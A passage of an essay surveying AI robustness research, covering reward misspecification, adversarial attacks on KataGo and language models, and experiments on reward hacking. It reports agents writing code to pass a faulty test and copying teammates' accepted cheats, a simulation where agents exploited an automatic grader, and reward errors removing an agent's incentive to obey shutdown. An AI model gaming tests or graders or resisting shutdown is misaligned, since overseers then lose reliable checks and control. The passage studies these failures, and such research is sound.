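Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times for n = 1 and about four million times for n = 10. Real agents may learn much faster than this worst-case bound suggests, but the proof doesn't show this.

### When every candidate reward is wrong

All methods that infer a reward start with a set of candidate rewards, and the right one may not be among them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry a cup close to the table. None of the robot's candidate rewards depends on the distance to the table, so it attributes the push to something else. After enough pushes, it may become confident in a wrong reward.

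Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate both the reward and β, which here measures how well the person's actions fit a candidate reward. If the person's actions seem almost random under every candidate, the estimate of β is low, and the robot should give less weight to what it has inferred. They tested this with demonstrations and with people physically correcting a robot arm. They acknowledge that a larger set of candidates makes the problem harder to detect, because one of them will often explain a single push fairly well. The robot may then need many varied corrections to reveal that no candidate explains them all.

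An error of this kind can also affect shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017; CIRL is an older name for assistance games) gives examples where mistakes in the programmed rewards remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. This is less elegant than an assistance game, but it seems sensible if nobody can guarantee that the list of candidates is complete.

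A person who chooses a reward for a robot may be wrong about what the robot can do. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that, in some such cases, no single reward function produces the expected behaviour in both the person's model of the task and the robot's. It proposes that the robot search directly for a policy that meets the person's expectations, and recognise when none exists.

### When people have no settled preference

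Asking a person what they prefer works best when they already know the answer. If a care robot asks someone whether to tell their family about a minor fall, they may never have thought about it, and their answer may depend on how the robot words the question.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* assumes that people are uncertain about their preferences only because they haven't yet spent enough time and effort specifying them. If that is right, the agent can wait, explain the options and ask again later. But people may remain undecided on some questions however long they think, and they may change their minds on others.

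*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to differ from round toround, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins. This covers someone whose tastes change on their own, but not the harder case in which the assistant's behaviour changes what the person wants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more broadly that an assistance game still optimises a fixed model of human preferences, even if the model includes uncertainty.

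Another reply is to drop the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for allowing incomplete preferences, where someone neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good. An agent that treated the care robot's options this way could not choose between them by calculating an expected value, so it would need a separate rule, such as keeping both options open until the person decides. That rule fails if waiting is itself one of the options, for example if the family would want to know today.

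## Judging what the tests say about more capable agents

The simulated robots and Go programs in these experiments each do one task, but most people who worry about robustness are concerned about much more capable agents. Some researchers expect such failures to fade as agents gain skill, search more and learn from more data. Others think good worst-case behaviour needs separate work, however skilled the agent is.

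### The case that skill brings robustness

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers the optimists a general argument. It proposes that the games people enjoy have a common shape. If every strategy is placed at a height that represents its skill, the middle holds a wide band of strategies that beat one another in loops, as in rock-paper-scissors. The band narrows towards the top, where skill decides almost every result. If this is right, a very strong program should have few opponents that beat it but lose to other strong players.

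Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in samples of strategies from nine games. For most of the games, they built about 1,000 players by varying a search program's random seed and how far it looked ahead. Some of these players tried to lose. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in game records from two online chess servers.

These samples probably leave out the opponents that matter most here, which are those that target one particular victim's mistakes. A search program with a new random seed doesn't do this, and neither do most people who play chess online. The 2020 experiments also used a Go board that was only 3×3.

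The theory allows absurd defeats because it ranks groups of strategies rather than individual ones. To form the top group, Czarnecki and colleagues calculate an equilibrium over all strategies and take the ones it uses. They then remove these and repeat to form the next group. Suppose we add a fourth option to rock-paper-scissors, called twig, which beats rock but loses to paper and scissors. The equilibrium is still to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and twig loses to this mixture on average, so twig is in the second group. Yet a player who always chooses rock loses to twig every time. KataGo could be in the same position as the rock player, with the cyclic adversary as twig.

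Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, the players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then look up in a fixed table who should win. Nobody would play like this, and the strategies are weak. But Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm told to beat a particular opponent may find a very weak strategy that does so. They recommend training against a large and varied population. In their experiments, small populations kept cycling through strategies, while large enough ones almost always reached the best strategies. Their theory therefore supports population training more than it supports trusting self-play.

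The optimists can also point to results from Go, where extra search lowered the attackers' win rates and defended programs usually took more compute to beat. A defender may not need perfect robustness if an attack takes more effort than it is worth.

Another argument is based on people, who seem to be little affected by adversarial examples. Gleave told Filan in 2020 that some researchers he respected expected the problem to disappear once image classifiers matched human accuracy on natural images. He added that evolution may have trained people adversarially, since prey animals try to camouflage themselves. If so, people's robustness might depend on that training as well as on general ability.

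### The case that robustness needs separate work

The opposing argument is that Go was a favourable setting for robustness. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was superhuman by a large margin, and in an adversarial game, performance in ordinary play should be a good guide to worst-case performance.

In his talk of 9 December 2023, Gleave said that AlphaZero won 99.97% of its games against the original AlphaGo, and that KataGo beats AlphaZero about 98% of the time. He had therefore thought that "if anything's robust, it should be this". The cyclic attack still worked, and giving KataGo about 2,400 times as much search lowered the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. Tseng and colleagues conclude that if designers can't make such a strong agent robust in a self-contained game, robustness in open-ended tasks will probably be even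 harder to achieve.

That last step is plausible but not certain. An attacker in Go has hundreds of moves to set up a bad position, and KataGo can't refuse to play or ask for help. It also learned almost entirely from copies of itself, whereas a language model learns from an enormous variety of human writing. But the Go results do show that superhuman average performance is not enough to guarantee robustness. Researchers still disagree about whether the resources needed for an attack grow faster than the resources attackers have, and studies of language models are more useful for answering that question.

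### Model size and the cost of an attack

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a FAR.AI study that Gleave co-wrote, tested models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models did a simple classification task, such as recognising spam. An algorithm altered the text without changing the right answer, and the researchers counted how many of the models' previously correct answers became wrong.

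Size alone was an unreliable defence. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse under attack than one about a fiftieth of its size. When models compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

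Adversarial training worked much better, cutting the attack's success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to learn a defence. They also resisted slightly modified attacks better, but no model reliably resisted attacks that had changed more.

To compare attack with defence on the spam task, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results roughly fit

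A = c · Dᵏ

where A is the attacker's compute, D is the compute spent on adversarial training, and c and k depend on the model. In every model they studied, k was less than 1. If k were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would force the attacker to spend only 41% more, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would come out ahead. However, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues point out that if this continued, a large enough model would cost more to attack than to defend.

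This is the best evidence for long-run optimism, but it is an extrapolation from small classifiers, one main kind of attack and one kind of defence. The attacker's advantage was also greater when the attack differed from those used in training.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute it took to break ten language models that write answers. They object to reporting only how often attacks succeed. If one model fails on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have a 100% failure rate after ten attempts, but the second took far more effort to break. In one family of models, the largest took 20 times as much compute to break as the smallest under the attack that used the most compute, but only 2.8 times as much under the attack that used the least. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to security, since attackers can choose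 the method that needs the least compute.

Further training didn't always help either. One model was most robust at an intermediate stage of training. Extra safety training on another model made two attacks harder but a third more successful. Within a single model, the effort needed to get a harmful answer varied by up to about five times between kinds of harm. Averaging that effort can therefore hide a weak spot, just as averaging returns can.

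### More computation at the moment of use

A language model can spend longer reasoning before it answers, much as KataGo can search more positions before it moves. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether longer reasoning helps models resist attacks. They gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, tasks such as arithmetic problems. An attacker controlled part of the text and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. In many cases, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained them against these attacks.

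This result is encouraging because adversarial training usually has to anticipate the attack. But it held mainly for tasks with a clear right answer. When the models had to apply a vaguer policy about harmful requests, attackers could often find a wording that did not clearly break it, and longer reasoning did not solve this problem. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who applies a law better with more time to think but still has to work with the law's loopholes.

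McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that longer reasoning also did little against altered images, reducing the attack's success against one OpenAI model only from 46% to 39%. They suspected that a model must already be able to make some sense of an altered image to reason usefully about it. To test this, they compared three image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training, and told each to ignore the attacker's content. The instruction made the most robust model much harder to attack, had little effect on the middle one, and did not help the least robust one.

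McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra computation mainly helps models that are already fairly robust. KataGo's results fit this pattern because its extra search relied on the same network that misjudged rings.

The benefit also depends on whether the attacker can see the model's reasoning. Wu and Xiang (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models became more robust when they reasoned for longer, but only if their reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could read it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A developer who reports that reasoning improves robustness should therefore say whether the attacker could see the reasoning.

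### When other agents cheat

Language-model agents increasingly work in teams, where they can read one another's work. This creates a distribution shift that single-agent tests don't cover. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this shift in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty and would reject correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

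When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the share of agents who cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
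|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because a sentence in the team instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, though they had not seen anyone else cheat.

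Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply show the agent a method that works. Both seem to play a part. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating even though it showed no method. Agents also copied cheats that clearly had not been permitted. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent copying if other agents can still read it.

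Cheating could also spread without any labels. Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. The warnings were much less effective in teams whose record already included an accepted cheat, where 82% of agents still cheated.

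The effect has limits, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again later in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Susceptibility also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

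The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar case in a larger research system, a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. After 57 minutes, when the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a way to exploit the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

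Such incidents don't show how strongly agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion. Vaid's controlled experiments mostly avoid this problem because the experimenter decided what each agent saw. They are good evidence that seeing a cheat can cause an agent to cheat, but they can't measure how often a first cheat appears in ordinary use. Anthropic has begun studying how agents interact and says it is still very uncertain what those interactions will look like at scale.

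### Objections to the research programme

Gleave partly agrees with the objection that companies will fix robustness anyway because unreliable products lose money. He told Filan that regulation and the fear of bad publicity would create a lot of demand for testing. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (27 August 2019), he doubted that AI researchers would focus on reliability before they faced strong outside or commercial pressure. He thought self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record because their dangers were so obvious.

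Commercial pressure does less to fix faults that nobody has noticed. A company that tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have seen a cheating rate of 7%. A company may also want to fix a fault without knowing how. KataGo's developers responded quickly to the cyclic attack, but new versions of the attack still beat their program.

In 2019 Gleave estimated a 20–30% chance that AI safety problems would be solved by default and about a 10% chance that they would be so hard that nothing could be done. That left 60–70% for cases where safety work might make a difference. He also told AI Impacts that without extra safety efforts, advanced AI would have a 60–70% chance of posing a significant risk of harm. He thought such efforts might lower this to 30–40%, or to 10–20% at best. He stressed how uncertain these rough personal estimates were.

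He said that evidence of "inner optimizers" would make him more pessimistic. These are trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, which may not be the one their designers intended. The later CoinRun experiments found agents with the wrong goal, but didn't show that the networks were searching for ways to achieve it.

Another objection is that games are unrepresentative and future systems will be built differently. When Filan raised the second point in 2020, Gleave replied that the underlying problem wasn't specific to deep networks and arises whenever a powerful learning system trains on too few of the situations it might meet. The language-model results partly support him, since systems built and trained differently show some of the same patterns. Known attacks are fairly easy to block, new ones often get through, and extra computation helps only to a point. But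 rates measured in games, such as a 72% win rate in Go, can't be used to estimate how often a language-model agent will fail.

Some critics accept that attacks work but think deliberate attackers are not the main danger. They have a fair point about priorities, because a fault that takes thousands of GPU days to find may almost never arise by chance, just as large, vulnerable rings rarely appear in ordinary games of Go. For accidents, how often a fault occurs matters more than how much computation it takes to find. However, some of the failures that adversarial testing is meant to find can happen without an attacker. Vaid's agents failed because of what their teammates did, and a policy trained on a flawed reward model can learn to exploit it without anyone intending this.

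The most serious objection to working on robustness is that wrong goals matter more. Gleave himself warned in 2023 that a robust agent with a bad goal may be more dangerous than a fragile one, and no number of failed attacks can show that the goal is right. He also told Filan that if a training method inherently produces bad outcomes, tests "only buy you time" until someone finds a better method. This is a good reason not to work on robustness alone, but a weaker reason to neglect it, because designers use learned models to judge and correct an agent's behaviour, and those models can be fragile too. It can also be hard to tell whether a failure comes from a wrong goal or a lack of robustness. Vaid's agents mostly followed the rule when alone but broke it around others, which could mean that they had the right goal but held it weakly, or that they had learned to do whatever the grader accepts.

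### Reading a passed test

When an agent passes a test, the tester should first work out how high the failure rate could still be. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Claude Opus 5.5 had no failures in the 84 trials of Vaid's experiment. An agent with a true failure rate of 3.5% would have about a 5% chance of matching that record, so the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%, at the 95% confidence level. A tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%.

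Even this limit applies only to situations like those in the test. In the CheatBench experiments, for example, Phan and colleagues found that the same model cheated on most of the mathematics tasks. The limit also gives little information about the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

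After a test with a trained attacker, the tester can claim that this attack, with this access and this much compute, beat this version of the agent at most a certain share of the time. The claim is stronger if the same attack succeeds against an older version with a known fault, because this shows that the attack was working. The attacker should also know about the defence and try to get around it. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues on 12 recent defences. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

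It also helps to report how the attacker's success changed as it used more compute. If success was still rising when the testing budget ran out, the tester doesn't know how successful the attack could become. Howe and colleagues warn that resisting today's best attacks does not guarantee safety later, when attackers can run them for longer.

### Reading a failed test

A failed test supports a firmer claim than a passed one, because one reproducible failure proves that the weakness exists. The compute the attacker used is an upper limit on the compute needed to find it. To explain why the agent failed, the tester still needs controls, such as an opponent that moves at random or a level with the coin hidden. Without them, the tester can mistake ordinary inability for exploitation or a wrong goal.

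The failure doesn't show how often the problem will arise in ordinary use, because the attacker went looking for it. It also doesn't show that other agents have the same problem. To find out, the tester has to try the attack on them, and a weak result may only mean that the attack needs adapting. For example, the cyclic attack worked much better against other Go programs when a human expert carried it out.

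If the developers train the agent against the attack and it then withstands it, they can claim to have blocked that attack. To claim that the agent has become more robust in general, they need to train a new attacker against the repaired agent and show that this attacker needs substantially more compute to succeed.
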